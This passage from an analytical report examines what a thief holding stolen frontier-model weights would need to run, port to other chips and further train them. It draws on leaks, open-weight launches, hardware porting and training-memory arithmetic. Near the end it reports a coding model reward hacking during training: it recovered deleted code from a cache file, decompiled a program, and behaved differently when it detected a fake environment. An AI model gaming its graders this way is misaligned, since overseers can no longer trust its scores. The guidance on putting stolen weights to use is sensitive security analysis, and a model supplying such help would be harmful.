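The model needs some of the spare memory for data about the conversation so far. In one set-up LMSYS describes for K3, this data takes about 27 kilobytes per token on each chip, so a conversation of a million tokens would need about 27 gigabytes on every chip. A thief who is short of memory can convert 8-bit weights to 4 bits, though this usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

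*Kimi K3 from day zero*, by the small hosting company Umans, reports that K3's files came to 1.56 terabytes, or about 4.5 bits per weight. A server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips has 1,536 gigabytes of memory, so the weights were about 24 gigabytes too large. Umans could use either two of these servers or one with newer B300 chips, which have more memory. Running out of memory is the easiest of these failures to diagnose, because the program won't start or stops partway through. Speed and cost are a separate problem. The first pair of B200 servers Umans set up could safely handle only two agent sessions at once.

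### Checking the outputs

A copy that gives sensible answers may still be faulty. While adapting SGLang to K3, engineers tried to save memory by recalculating one set of values instead of storing it, but their formula differed slightly from the original. LMSYS reports that every output looked correct while the model's internal summary of the conversation gradually drifted from its correct value. The engineers fixed this by making the new calculation match the old one bit for bit, which they could do because they had a correct version for comparison.

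Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes six checks for companies that host its models, covering settings, text in images, varied pictures, long mathematical problems, tool calls and programming. The mathematical problems require long answers, which expose memory faults and losses of precision that short tests miss. Moonshot ran all six checks in about 15 hours on two eight-chip servers, so testing costs little compared with obtaining the chips.

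If the public can use the original model, a thief can send the same prompts to the stolen copy and the official service and compare the answers. If the model is unreleased, the thief might have only the benchmark scores in a stolen internal document, or nothing at all, to compare against, and would not know whether a disappointing answer came from a bug in the setup or from the model itself.

### Three leaked models

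Outsiders got all three of the best-known leaked models running within days. The first leak was in October 2022, when intruders took image models and some source code from NovelAI, a company that sells AI storytelling and image generation. The models were modified versions of Stable Diffusion, an image model that anyone could download, so free software for running them already existed.

That software still needed adjusting. Stable Diffusion represents the prompt using the last layer of a text-reading network, but NovelAI explained in a technical post that it had trained its models with the second-to-last layer. It had also tripled the maximum prompt length and added small extra networks to steer the images. *CLiP Skip*, a user guide, warns that choosing the wrong layer will probably corrupt the images. According to the change log on novelai.dev, a Chinese-language community guide, the latest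 version of the software could run on a graphics card with only 4 gigabytes of memory by October 10, and a new setting brought images close to those of the official service by October 11.

Meta's LLaMA language models leaked in early March 2023, about a week after the company began taking requests for access from researchers. Someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. gHacks' *Brace for impact* quotes a user who had the smallest model, with 7 billion weights, running in about 22 gigabytes of memory on March 4. A week later, the developer Georgi Gerganov had written a program called llama.cpp that ran the same model on a laptop. Willison (2023) tried llama.cpp on March 11, and the model took up 4 gigabytes after conversion to 4 bits per weight.

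Meta had published code for running LLaMA, and the developer shawwn (2023) told The Verge that using it took very little expertise. But the results were so poor that many people on Twitter decided the model was bad. Shawwn blamed the default settings, which made the program choose too randomly among likely tokens (the temperature was too high) and did nothing to stop the model from repeating itself. Shawwn thought the largest model came close to OpenAI's GPT-3 with different settings. This was one user's impression, but it shows how a thief could have a correct copy of a model and still underestimate it.

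The third leak, in early 2024, was a Mistral model known as Miqu. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked it, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. The leaked copy was quantised and carried a watermark. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that it matched or beat Mixtral in most of the first tests by outsiders. Mistral had built Miqu by retraining Meta's Llama 2, so existing software could run it. Others soon developed it further. The maker of *Senku 70B Full GGUF* converted the low-precision weights back to a fuller format and then fine-tuned them.

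These leaks show that a thief doesn't need the developer's staff to run a model of a familiar design. Outsiders didn't have to discover a secret architecture in any of them, because Stable Diffusion and Llama 2 were already public and Meta itself had published LLaMA's code. The models were also small. The largest LLaMA model had 65 billion weights, less than a fortieth as many as Kimi K3.

### How well outsiders run open-weight models

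Open-weight releases provide evidence on much larger models. Moonshot published K3's weights on July 27, 2026. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) announced support for the model that day, as did SGLang. Umans, which had no partnership with Moonshot and no advance notice of how the model worked, had it running for users before the day ended. TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reports that Microsoft's cloud customers could use it by July 30. DeepInfra (2026), another host, announced the model on August 10.

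A company can run a model quickly and still run it badly. In November 2025 Moonshot used 4,000 requests to compare its own service with other companies' copies of Kimi K2. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* gives results for twelve companies that hosted the September 2025 version. Every tool call had the correct format at five of them, but only about 72 or 73 per cent did at four others.

Moonshot also measured whether each copy called a tool on the same requests as the official service. It used the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of two shares, the share of the copy's tool calls that the official service also made and the share of the official service's calls that the copy also made. Because the model chooses tokens partly at random, the official service averaged only 84 per cent when Moonshot compared it with itself. Ten of the twelve companies reached 80 per cent, which Moonshot considers acceptable.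 Groq scored 69.5 per cent, although all its calls had the correct format. Nebius scored 50.6 per cent and made about half as many tool calls as Moonshot's service.

Moonshot itself sells access to K2, so it benefits from showing that competitors run the model badly. But it published its test program and half of its test data, so others could check the results. Some of the failures had simple causes. Moonshot advised hosts to update their software, correct the labels of earlier tool calls and force the output into the required format. It later found that a significant portion of the poor benchmark scores users had reported came from wrong settings for the random choice of tokens, the same kind of fault that shawwn had found in LLaMA.

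The five companies with perfect formatting show that outsiders can match the original on at least this measure. The others were professional hosts with paying customers, published documentation and a developer they could ask for help, but some still had faults in more than a quarter of their tool calls.

The speed of the K3 launch depended on help that a thief with a secret model would not have. Five days before the release, vLLM (2026) wrote that first-day support rarely comes from a single piece of code written after an announcement. Moonshot had shared details of the architecture in advance and written the first version of the code for running K3 on vLLM. Engineers from Nvidia and AMD had adapted it to their chips, and selected companies had tested it with the real weights. Umans had no partnership, but it relied on this software and credited the people who wrote it. Moonshot also released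 a technical report and some of its own chip-level code with the weights (The Decoder, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, 2026).

Open-weight releases therefore make running a stolen model with a new and secret architecture look easier than it would be. The size of the gap depends mainly on whether the thief also took the inference code. If so, the remaining work would resemble what hosts do when they adapt a published model to their own machines. Otherwise, the thief would have to do alone, and without a description to start from, what several companies did together for K3.

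A thief may also accept a less reliable copy than a hosting company needs. Customers may leave a host whose tool calls often fail, but a thief can check each call and retry any that fail. vLLM recommends that legitimate users of K3 do the same, because the model occasionally produces tool calls that its own software can't read.

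## How far does optimisation tie a model to its original cluster?

Engineers choose the sizes of a frontier model's tables, the number of its experts and its number format to suit the chips they expect to use, and they write software for those chips and the links between them. The strongest version of the argument from optimisation is that the model, chips, links and software form a single design, so the weights lose much of their value when a thief moves them to another cluster.

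DeepSeek's models give this argument some support. Some layers of its V3 model have tables 18,432 numbers wide. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) explains that Nvidia's H100 chips work best on blocks of 128 numbers. If 16 chips share such a table, each gets nine full blocks, but if 32 chips share it, each gets four and a half and wastes some of its computing capacity. DeepSeek also chose the number format of a later version, V3.1, to suit a coming generation of Chinese chips.

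A model can lose value in three ways when it is moved to a different cluster. It may not run at all, it may give worse answers, or it may give the right answers slowly and at high cost. Only the first would prevent a thief from using the model.

### One model on several kinds of chip

DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion weights, ran into all three problems within weeks of its release in April 2026. Engineers at the research firm SemiAnalysis tested it from the first day on chips from several makers. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports that the model mostly worked immediately on Nvidia chips with vLLM and SGLang.

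V4 Pro did not work on TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's own inference engine. One routine there was written for internal lists of 4,096 numbers, but V4 Pro's lists have 7,168, so the program stopped with an error. Nvidia's engineers removed the check that raised the error without adding support for the longer lists. The model then ran but produced invalid text for more than a week, until SemiAnalysis traced the fault and wrote a fix.

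The model worked on AMD's MI355X chips, but each user got only one or two tokens per second, which is slower than most people read. AMD's engineers increased its throughput, the total number of tokens per second, more than a hundredfold in 26 days.

All these faults were in the software, and engineers corrected them without changing the weights. They had advantages that a thief might lack, including a published description of the model and, in AMD's case, colleagues who had designed the chip. Still, the hundredfold slowdown disappeared in a month, so it tied the model only weakly to its original cluster.

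### What has to match

Most of AMD's improvement came from writing kernels. A kernel is a small program that carries out one step of the calculation on one type of chip. It controls which numbers the chip loads and when, and which circuits work on them. Where no suitable kernel exists, engineers can use general-purpose code, which does the same arithmetic much more slowly. Kernels written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, do not run on Huawei's Ascend chips, which have their own platform, CANN.

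The number format can also tie a model to a chip. V4 Pro stores its expert weights in 4 bits and its attention weights in 8. The AMD chips could not use the 4-bit weights at first, so SemiAnalysis ran a version with 8 bits throughout. Converting to a larger format need not make the answers worse, because the 8-bit format can represent every value the 4-bit one can. But the chips then have to store and read about twice as much data for the experts.

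A thief whose chips have less memory needs more of them, so the links between chips matter more. Chips in the same server exchange data much faster than chips in different servers, as Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains. Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems join 72 chips with fast links, instead of the usual eight. In one early test of V4 Pro, Shan and colleagues got up to five times better results from a GB200 system than from ordinary servers with the related B200 chip. A thief with only ordinary servers might see results that much worse, though the loss would probably be smaller for most uses.

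With a mixture-of-experts model, engineers must also decide which chips hold which experts. They usually give each chip a few, and the software sends each token to the chips that hold the experts it needs. Some experts are used much more than others, so some chips are overloaded while others sit idle. DeepSeek's load balancer copies the busiest experts onto several chips and puts rarely used ones on the same chips as busier ones. In the SGLang team's tests, it made the model 1.49 times as fast at reading prompts and 2.54 times as fast at writing answers.

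The weight file does not record which experts are busy. But a thief can count this while running the model, and would have to do so anyway, because it depends on what the users ask. LMSYS warns that the balancer works well only if its statistics resemble the actual requests. The original developer's arrangement of experts, made for millions of customers, might not suit a thief who wants the model mainly for writing code.

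The last tie is batching, which means handling many users' requests together. To produce a token, the chips must read the weights from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. If they work on 64 conversations at once, they can read each weight once and use it 64 times.

### What a poor inference stack costs

An example shows how much batching matters. A dense model (one that uses all its weights for every token) with 100 billion 8-bit weights takes up 100 gigabytes, or 0.1 terabytes. Eight chips that together read 26.8 terabytes per second can read all the weights 26.8 ÷ 0.1 = 268 times per second.

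Each pass produces one token for each user, so a single user gets 268 tokens per second. If 64 users share every pass, the chips produce 268 × 64 = 17,152 tokens per second in total, as long as memory speed remains the limit. Each weight takes part in about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, so this rate requires about 3.4 quadrillion operations per second. Eight of Nvidia's H800 chips can perform up to 15.8 quadrillion at 8 bits, so in theory memory speed is still the limit. Real systems are slower, because the chips also have to read the stored data about each conversation and wait for one another.

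Suppose a thief's inference stack reaches only a fifth of the possible speed. The table gives the cost if each chip rents for $2 per hour.

| Inference stack | Users at once | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full memory speed | 64 | 268 | 17,152 | $0.26 |
| A fifth of that speed | 64 | 54 | 3,430 | $1.30 |
| Full memory speed | 1 | 268 | 268 | $17 |
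| A fifth of that speed | 1 | 54 | 54 | $83 |

The worst case costs about 320 times as much per token as the best. A company selling tokens on the open market could not survive at that price. But the one user in the last row still gets 54 tokens per second, faster than anyone can read, and pays $83 per million tokens. That would be cheap for someone who wanted the model for a few valuable jobs, such as finding flaws in a particular program. A poor inference stack therefore reduces the thief's throughput but doesn't stop them from using the model.

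Most of the difference comes from the number of users, which has little to do with skill. Even a thief with perfect software would pay $17 per million tokens to run only one conversation. An agent system that works on many parts of a task at once could fill the batch without outside customers.

The calculation is more complicated for a mixture-of-experts model. With one user, the chips can skip the weights of most experts, but with many users, nearly every expert is used on every pass and the chips have to read almost all the weights. Such a model needs very large batches to run cheaply, which is why its developer may spread one copy over a hundred chips or more.

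### DeepSeek's system and a copy of it

DeepSeek published an unusually detailed account of such a system in early 2025. It covers 24 hours, from noon on February 27, of running V3 and R1, a long-reasoning model built from V3. According to DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), a translation of the account, the service used 226.75 servers on average and 278 at peak, each with eight H800 chips. It took in 608 billion tokens and produced 168 billion. It could reuse stored results from earlier requests for 342 billion of the input tokens.

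DeepSeek put the cost at $87,072 a day, assuming $2 per chip per hour. That is about 52 cents per million output tokens, including the cost of reading the prompts. Each server that wrote answers produced about 14,800 tokens per second, according to Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*. Each user received 20 to 22 tokens per second, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6*, so each of these servers must have worked on about 700 conversations at once. DeepSeek used separate groups of servers for reading prompts and writing answers, and each group that wrote answers had 18 servers, or 144 chips.

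By May 5, 2025, the SGLang team had built its own version on 12 servers with H100 chips. With prompts of 2,000 tokens, each server generated 22,282 tokens per second, more than DeepSeek reported, but DeepSeek's conversations were more than twice as long. For a closer comparison, the team used conversations of 4,000 tokens and simulated multi-token prediction, a technique for guessing several tokens ahead, because SGLang could not yet fully combine it with the rest of the system. The result was 17,373 tokens per second, 6.6 per cent below what DeepSeek had measured in its own test.

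The copy processed prompts 20 per cent more slowly than the original did in DeepSeek's test, or about 6 per cent more slowly if the team assumed a perfect balance between experts. Users would have waited two to five seconds for the first token and then received about ten per second, half the rate DeepSeek's customers got.

The hardware change was small, because the H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The team also had a lot of help. DeepSeek had published the design and the code for three important parts, which handle communication between chips, arithmetic for the experts and load balancing, and engineers from Nvidia and LinkedIn contributed. As with Kimi K3, someone who stole a secret model would have no such help, although the published parts would be useful if the model had a similar design.

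The SGLang team also ran the model in the conventional way, splitting its tables between 16 chips at a time. On the same hardware, this produced about a fifth as many output tokens as DeepSeek's special inference methods did. A thief who knew none of those methods would still have had a working model.

Weaker chips slow a model down more, but perhaps less than their specifications suggest. Nvidia's H20 has only about 15 per cent of the H800's computing power at 8 bits. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) reports that an eight-chip H20 server running R1 could read 16,500 tokens per second and write 5,700, with prompts of 4,096 tokens. The SGLang team's H100 servers had read about three times as many with prompts of that length. The engineers using the H20 had tuned their software carefully for it, so a thief might not do as well at first.

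### Claude on three kinds of chip

Anthropic's experience is better evidence about secret models, because it runs its Claude models on three different kinds of chip: Nvidia's, Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPUs. According to *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, the company expects the same quality of answers from all of them. Claude is therefore not tied to one type of cluster, but each type needs its own optimisations, and Anthropic has to check every change on all of them. In August and early September 2025, three faults got past these checks.

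One was a routing error that could have happened on any hardware. From August 5, Anthropic's system sent some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer conversations. This affected about 0.8 per cent of requests at first, but a routine change later in the month increased the share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour. About 30 per cent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

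The other two faults arose on TPUs. On August 25, Anthropic installed a faulty configuration that sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some users who wrote in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an answer, and others got code with obvious errors.

The remaining fault had a longer history. Claude calculates next-token probabilities in a 16-bit format, but part of the TPU natively works in 32 bits. To save time, Google's compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, moved some steps to 32 bits and left others at 16. Different steps could then rank different tokens as most likely, and the most likely token sometimes dropped out of the list of candidates. Anthropic found the problem in December 2024 and worked around it.

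In August 2025 Anthropic's engineers rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. This exposed a different bug, in a fast approximate method of finding the most likely tokens. The method sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and configurations. Whether the bug appeared also depended on which operations had run before it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic finally switched to the exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

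Anthropic's own tests did not reveal the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Users noticed first, and the company still took weeks to link their complaints to particular changes. A thief would have far fewer users and no Google engineers to ask for help. But faults like these spoil only some answers. They would make a stolen model less reliable for long tasks, where one bad token can break a program, but not useless.

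### DeepSeek on Huawei chips

Moving a model from American to Chinese chips is a harder test. DeepSeek built V3 and R1 for Nvidia hardware, and according to Shan and colleagues, only Nvidia's software could run them at release. 东方财富网's *国芯训练国模！DeepSeek下一代大模型计划用昇腾芯片训练* (2026) reports that Huawei's leaders decided on January 28, 2025 that its cloud service should quickly support DeepSeek's models, and that engineers from both companies worked on it over the lunar new year holiday. In DeepSeek's tests, Huawei's Ascend 910C reached about 60 per cent of the H100's inference performance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*.

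A thief who stole an American model and had only Chinese chips would be in a similar position, except that Huawei had the developer's cooperation. A loss of 40 per cent per chip would be a nuisance, but the thief could make up for it by using two chips in place of one.

V4 moved to other chips faster because DeepSeek had prepared for it. Baptista reported for Reuters in April 2026 that DeepSeek had given Huawei early access to the model but had not shared it with American chipmakers. Chips from Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese maker, could run V4 on the day of its release. Chips other than Nvidia's had previously taken months to catch up with new models, according to TrendForce. The Hangzhou municipal government's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (2026) reports that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence also said on release day that its FlagOS software could run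 the smaller V4 Flash on a range of chips. DeepSeek still warned that V4's throughput would be a problem until the second half of the year, when Huawei expected to supply its new Ascend 950 chips, according to the South China Morning Post.

By December 2026, DeepSeek was handling substantial customer traffic for a newer model, V4.1 Flash, on the Ascend 950. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that over two hours of operation, the average request contained about 98,000 tokens, the median wait for the first token of the answer was 277 milliseconds, and each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens per second.

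The short wait depends heavily on stored results. *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily (科技日报), reports that the system could reuse earlier work for 97.2 per cent of the input, so the chips had to read only about 2,750 new tokens in an average request. The figures show that Ascend chips can run a commercial service well, but they are not enough for a fair comparison with Nvidia's chips.

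Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at the Chinese think tank CCID, told the newspaper that moving code to a different chip is not enough to get the best performance from that chip. DeepSeek had adapted the arithmetic, the way the chips fetch data and the communication between them. In his view, adapting a model to a Chinese chip used to count as a success if the model did little more than run, but a busy commercial service also has to be fast and stable.

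Much of this work is now public. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes DeepSeek's release of Ascend versions of its main kernel and communication libraries on September 30, 2026. In October DeepSeek published DeepInfer, an inference engine for both Nvidia and Huawei chips, and on December 1 or 2 it published the code it uses in production on Ascend. According to Zhong, the parts it has not released include the system that shares stored results between machines and the one that distributes work between copies of the model. A thief could still use the published code as a starting point for other models, especially those whose architecture resembles DeepSeek's.

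### Does training depend more on the hardware?

DeepSeek had much more trouble training models on Huawei's Ascend chips than running them. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had delayed its planned R2 model after persistent technical problems while training it on Ascend. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a successful training run, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The reported causes were unstable performance, slow links between chips and gaps in Huawei's software. DeepSeek used Nvidia chips for training and Huawei's for inference instead, as insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025) reports.

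The story comes from anonymous sources. If it is right, it is an unusually good comparison, because the same company, using chips and engineers from the same maker, succeeded in running a model but failed to train one.

Zhong considers inference easier than training to adapt to particular hardware because the weights stay the same. An operator can also run many separate copies, and if one server fails, only its own requests are lost. In training, thousands of chips have to work on the same set of weights. After every batch they exchange their results, and the whole cluster waits for the slowest chip. A local government in China that supported later work on Ascend said that training demands several times as much computing and communication as inference (Feng, 2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*).

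Small numerical differences also matter more in reinforcement learning, whereas someone who only wants answers from the model can usually ignore them. Shan and colleagues describe how DeepSeek wrote kernels for V4 that give exactly the same result whatever the batch size. DeepSeek did this to keep reinforcement learning stable, even though the kernels rule out some common ways of saving time.

The gap may be narrowing. In June 2026 a group that included Huawei said it had post-trained V4 Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, changing all 1.6 trillion weights. Tom's Hardware notes that the group gave no benchmark results, duration or measure of efficiency, and that post-training is a much smaller job than pretraining, for which DeepSeek used more than 32 trillion tokens. Huawei said its chips were also used for part of V4 Flash's training, but Quartz (2026) reports that outsiders don't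 know how much. DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its next model, V5, mainly on the Ascend 950 in 2027 (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*).

On this evidence, training depends more on hardware than inference does. But it needs a large, stable cluster with mature software, and many clusters besides the one that produced the stolen weights would do. A thief with enough Nvidia chips would not have the trouble DeepSeek had with Ascend. One with only Ascend chips could probably run a stolen model long before they could train a similar one.

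### Can AI agents do the porting?

All these moves have mainly taken engineers' time. Shan and colleagues describe thousands of engineering hours spent making V4 faster on several kinds of chip and two inference engines. An engineer works roughly 2,000 hours a year, so this may have been a few years' work for one person. A government could easily pay for that, but a small criminal group might not have anyone able to do it.

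AI agents could greatly reduce this work. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude took 11 days to move Bun, a program for running JavaScript code, from one programming language to another. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code. If agents can do this, the size of an inference stack is no longer much of an obstacle to rewriting it.

Bun is an ordinary program, however, so a translation is good enough if it does the same thing at a similar speed. A kernel has to make full use of a particular chip, so a faithful translation of an Nvidia kernel may be correct and still run badly on Ascend. The agents would need to know how the Ascend chip moves data, and its maker may not have published the details.

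But kernels suit agents well. Each is short, and an agent can measure its speed in seconds and check its results against slow general-purpose code, like the code AMD's engineers gradually replaced. An agent could try hundreds of versions overnight and keep the fastest one that gave the right numbers. A kernel could still pass many tests and fail in use. The TPU bug at Anthropic appeared only under certain conditions, and its behaviour changed when engineers looked for it.

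Sumner's example is therefore good evidence that agents can shorten the general programming work, but weaker evidence about the last large gains in speed. A thief could do without those gains for a while, because a slow version is enough to start using the model.

### Deliberate ties

A developer can also tie weights to particular hardware deliberately, by encrypting them with keys that only certain chips hold. This uses confidential computing, a group of techniques that keep data encrypted except inside a protected part of a chip. Someone who copied only the encrypted file could not run the model, and neither better kernels nor more chips would help. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (2025), Miles Brundage, who formerly worked on policy at OpenAI, argued that protecting weights is a realistic goal and that such techniques deserve urgent investment. He added that the versions then available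 did not scale to the weights of production models, and that nobody had tested them enough to trust them against serious attackers. The protection also lasts only while the keys and the decrypted weights stay inside the chips. A thief who obtained decrypted weights could move them as easily as any others.

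## What does it take to build a successor from stolen weights?

Since 2025, several companies have built better models from weights that another developer trained and published. They started roughly where a thief would, but they also had a documented architecture and working code. A thief with the same money and staff would therefore probably do somewhat worse.

Building on a model can range from an afternoon of fine-tuning to a new pretraining run. The table lists the main tasks from easiest to hardest. The order is approximate because distilling a large model into a very small one can cost less than a big reinforcement-learning run.

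| Task | What the stolen weights supply | What the thief still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Light fine-tuning | Almost everything | Some examples and a modest number of chips |
| Large-scale reinforcement learning | A model good enough to attempt hard tasks | Tasks, environments to run them in, graders and a stable training recipe |
| Continued pretraining | General knowledge to build on | A great deal of new data, a large cluster, and evaluations that detect progress |
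| Distillation into a new model | A teacher that answers any number of prompts and gives exact probabilities | Another model to train, well-chosen prompts, training code |
| Pretraining a better model from scratch | An architecture that works, and a source of synthetic data | Trillions of tokens of data, a full-sized cluster, a recipe and the results of earlier experiments |

### Memory for training

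To train a model, the software has to store the weights and also their gradients, which show which way and how strongly to adjust each weight. It also needs memory for the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into adjustments. The most common optimizer, Adam, keeps two running averages for every weight. With g for the gradient and θ for the weight, each step works like this:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

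v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

θ ← θ − η · m ÷ (√v + ε)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size; β₁ and β₂ are slightly below 1; and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. (Adam also corrects for both averages starting at zero.) The average m smooths out noise between batches of data. Dividing by the square root of v gives smaller steps to weights with large or erratic gradients.

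In standard mixed-precision training, the chips do most of the arithmetic in 16 bits but keep a second copy of the weights in 32 bits, because many adjustments are too small to register in 16. For a model with a trillion weights, the memory adds up as follows:

| Stored item | Bytes per weight | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in 16 bits | 2 | 2 TB |
| Gradients in 16 bits | 2 | 2 TB |
| Weights in 32 bits | 4 | 4 TB |
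| Adam's average of the gradients (m) | 4 | 4 TB |
| Adam's average of the squared gradients (v) | 4 | 4 TB |
| All of these | 16 | 16 TB |

Sixteen terabytes fill 200 chips with 80 gigabytes each, or 25 eight-chip servers. Running the same model in 16 bits takes 25 chips.

Training also needs memory for activations, the intermediate results that the software keeps from each pass through the model to calculate the gradients. Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-3*, give the example of a model with 46 layers that represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers. Even if the software stores only the output of each layer and recalculates everything else, a text of 48,000 tokens takes 46 × 48,000 × 4,096 × 2 bytes, or about 18 gigabytes. Moving these results to the servers' ordinary memory let the team train on texts of 72,000 tokens with almost no loss of speed.

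Low-rank fine-tuning needs much less memory. The software freezes each original table, W, and trains two much smaller tables, B and A, whose product it adds to W. A table with 7,168 rows and 7,168 columns holds about 51 million weights. At a rank of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, and together they hold about 229,000 weights, or 0.45 per cent as many. At the same ratio, a model with a trillion weights would have about 4.5 billion trainable ones, which need roughly 70 gigabytes at 16 bytes each. The frozen weights need no gradients or averages. Again leaving out activations, the whole job fits on 26 chips if the thief stores the frozen weights in 16 bits each, or on one eight-chip server if the thief stores them in 4 bits each.

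That is enough to change a model's style or teach it a specific skill. But the narrow tables can't hold much new knowledge, and the companies that made the biggest improvements to other developers' models changed all the weights.

Memory determines the smallest cluster that can train the model, but a thief also has to finish in a reasonable time. Training takes about six operations per token for each weight that the token passes through, three times as many as inference. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot, has 1.04 trillion weights but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, assumes that chips reach 15 to 35 per cent of their peak speed during pretraining. At 25 per cent, 200 of Nvidia's H800 chips could train a model like K2.5 on a trillion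 tokens in about 45 days, for around $430,000 at $2 per chip-hour. The same chips would need almost four years for 32 trillion tokens, roughly the number DeepSeek used to pretrain V4 Pro. A thief whose cluster is barely large enough to train a stolen model can therefore train it further, but can't pretrain a replacement in a reasonable time.

### What the thief can rebuild

Someone who copies weights from a server that only runs the model will not find Adam's running averages of gradients and squared gradients there, because inference doesn't use them. Their absence matters little, because both averages depend mostly on recent gradients, and the thief's own software calculates new gradients at every training step. With β₁ at 0.9, a gradient from 50 steps ago counts for about half a per cent as much as the latest one. With β₂ at 0.95, a common choice for language models, a squared gradient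 takes about 100 steps to fall to that level.

The main danger is in the first few steps, when the averages rest on very little data and a large update could damage the model. Engineers therefore start with a tiny learning rate and raise it gradually. Senghaas and colleagues, who began from another company's published weights, raised theirs from 0.00000001 to 0.00005 over 300 steps, and the loss then fell smoothly.

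The weights also don't show which optimizer the developer used. Senghaas and colleagues chose Muon, citing earlier research that found a model pretrained with Muon does best if later training uses it too. But using a different optimizer need not ruin the result. The American company Cursor first improved one of Moonshot's Kimi models with a variant of Adam, although Moonshot had trained it with a version of Muon.

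Lost data and environments are harder to replace, because they came from outside the model. Thieves may be able to extract parts of the training data from a stolen model, but not a list of the sources its developer rejected or the proportions in which the developer mixed the rest. For reinforcement learning, someone has to find thousands of suitable tasks, build a working computer environment for each, and write a grader that the model can't exploit.

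### Tasks and graders

A developer can build a successor without a larger pretraining run. OpenAI used to raise training compute about a hundredfold with each full generation of GPT, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. If post-training can produce much of the improvement between generations, a thief could hope to improve a stolen model mainly through reinforcement learning.

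In a common form of the method, the model attempts the same task several times and a grader gives each attempt a score, Sᵢ. The software calculates each attempt's advantage, Aᵢ = Sᵢ − mean(S). It then makes the tokens in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. If the model solves a task every time, or fails every time, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that task.

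The tasks therefore have to be about as hard as the model can manage, so the stronger the stolen model is, the fewer public tasks are useful for training it. Many tasks are free to download. Senghaas and colleagues, for example, used 21,200 math problems, 29,300 science problems, 11,600 logic puzzles and 8,600 programming problems, largely from public collections, and published the environments they built. But they rated the difficulty of these problems using models with only 4 billion weights and removed the ones that were too easy. A stolen frontier model would probably solve many of the remaining problems on every attempt and learn nothing from them.

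Cursor ran into this problem with Composer 2.5, a coding model it released in May 2026. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the model began to get most of its training problems right, so the company had to choose and create harder ones throughout the run. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for the previous version. For one type of task, an agent removes a feature from a program with a large set of tests. The model being trained must then write the feature again, and the tests grade the result.

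As the model improved, it also got better at cheating. On one task it found a leftover cache file, worked out its format and recovered part of the deleted code. On another it decompiled a program to reconstruct an interface that it should have written itself. Cursor found these tricks with monitoring software. Without such checks, a thief's model might learn to exploit faulty tasks, and its rising scores would look like progress.

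Graders also make mistakes. Senghaas and colleagues found that their program for checking mathematical answers rejected a noticeable share of correct ones, so they had a second model recheck every answer the program had marked wrong. Programming tasks need isolated environments where the model's code can run safely, and more than 4,000 of these ran at once during training. Their first design took up to 2.5 seconds per command because all requests went through one overloaded control system, so they built a replacement.

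Realistic tasks need a working environment as well as code. Federico Cassano, research lead for Cursor's Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that these environments are very difficult to construct. Testing a change to a database, for example, requires a running database. Public code on GitHub gives anyone plenty of raw material, and Cassano suggested that a model could install whatever each project needs. The environment must also closely resemble a real user's computer, because the model sometimes detects that it is in a fake one and tries tricks it would not use elsewhere.

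Cassano was open about most of Cursor's methods but declined to describe the reward signal, which scores the model's work during training. Cassano also declined to answer when the interviewer asked how to get more information out of each long attempt. Cursor had already published a detailed technical report, so it probably considers these withheld details the most valuable parts of its recipe. Someone who stole Composer's weights would have a model shaped by that scoring but could not read the scoring rules from the weights.

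### Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-3

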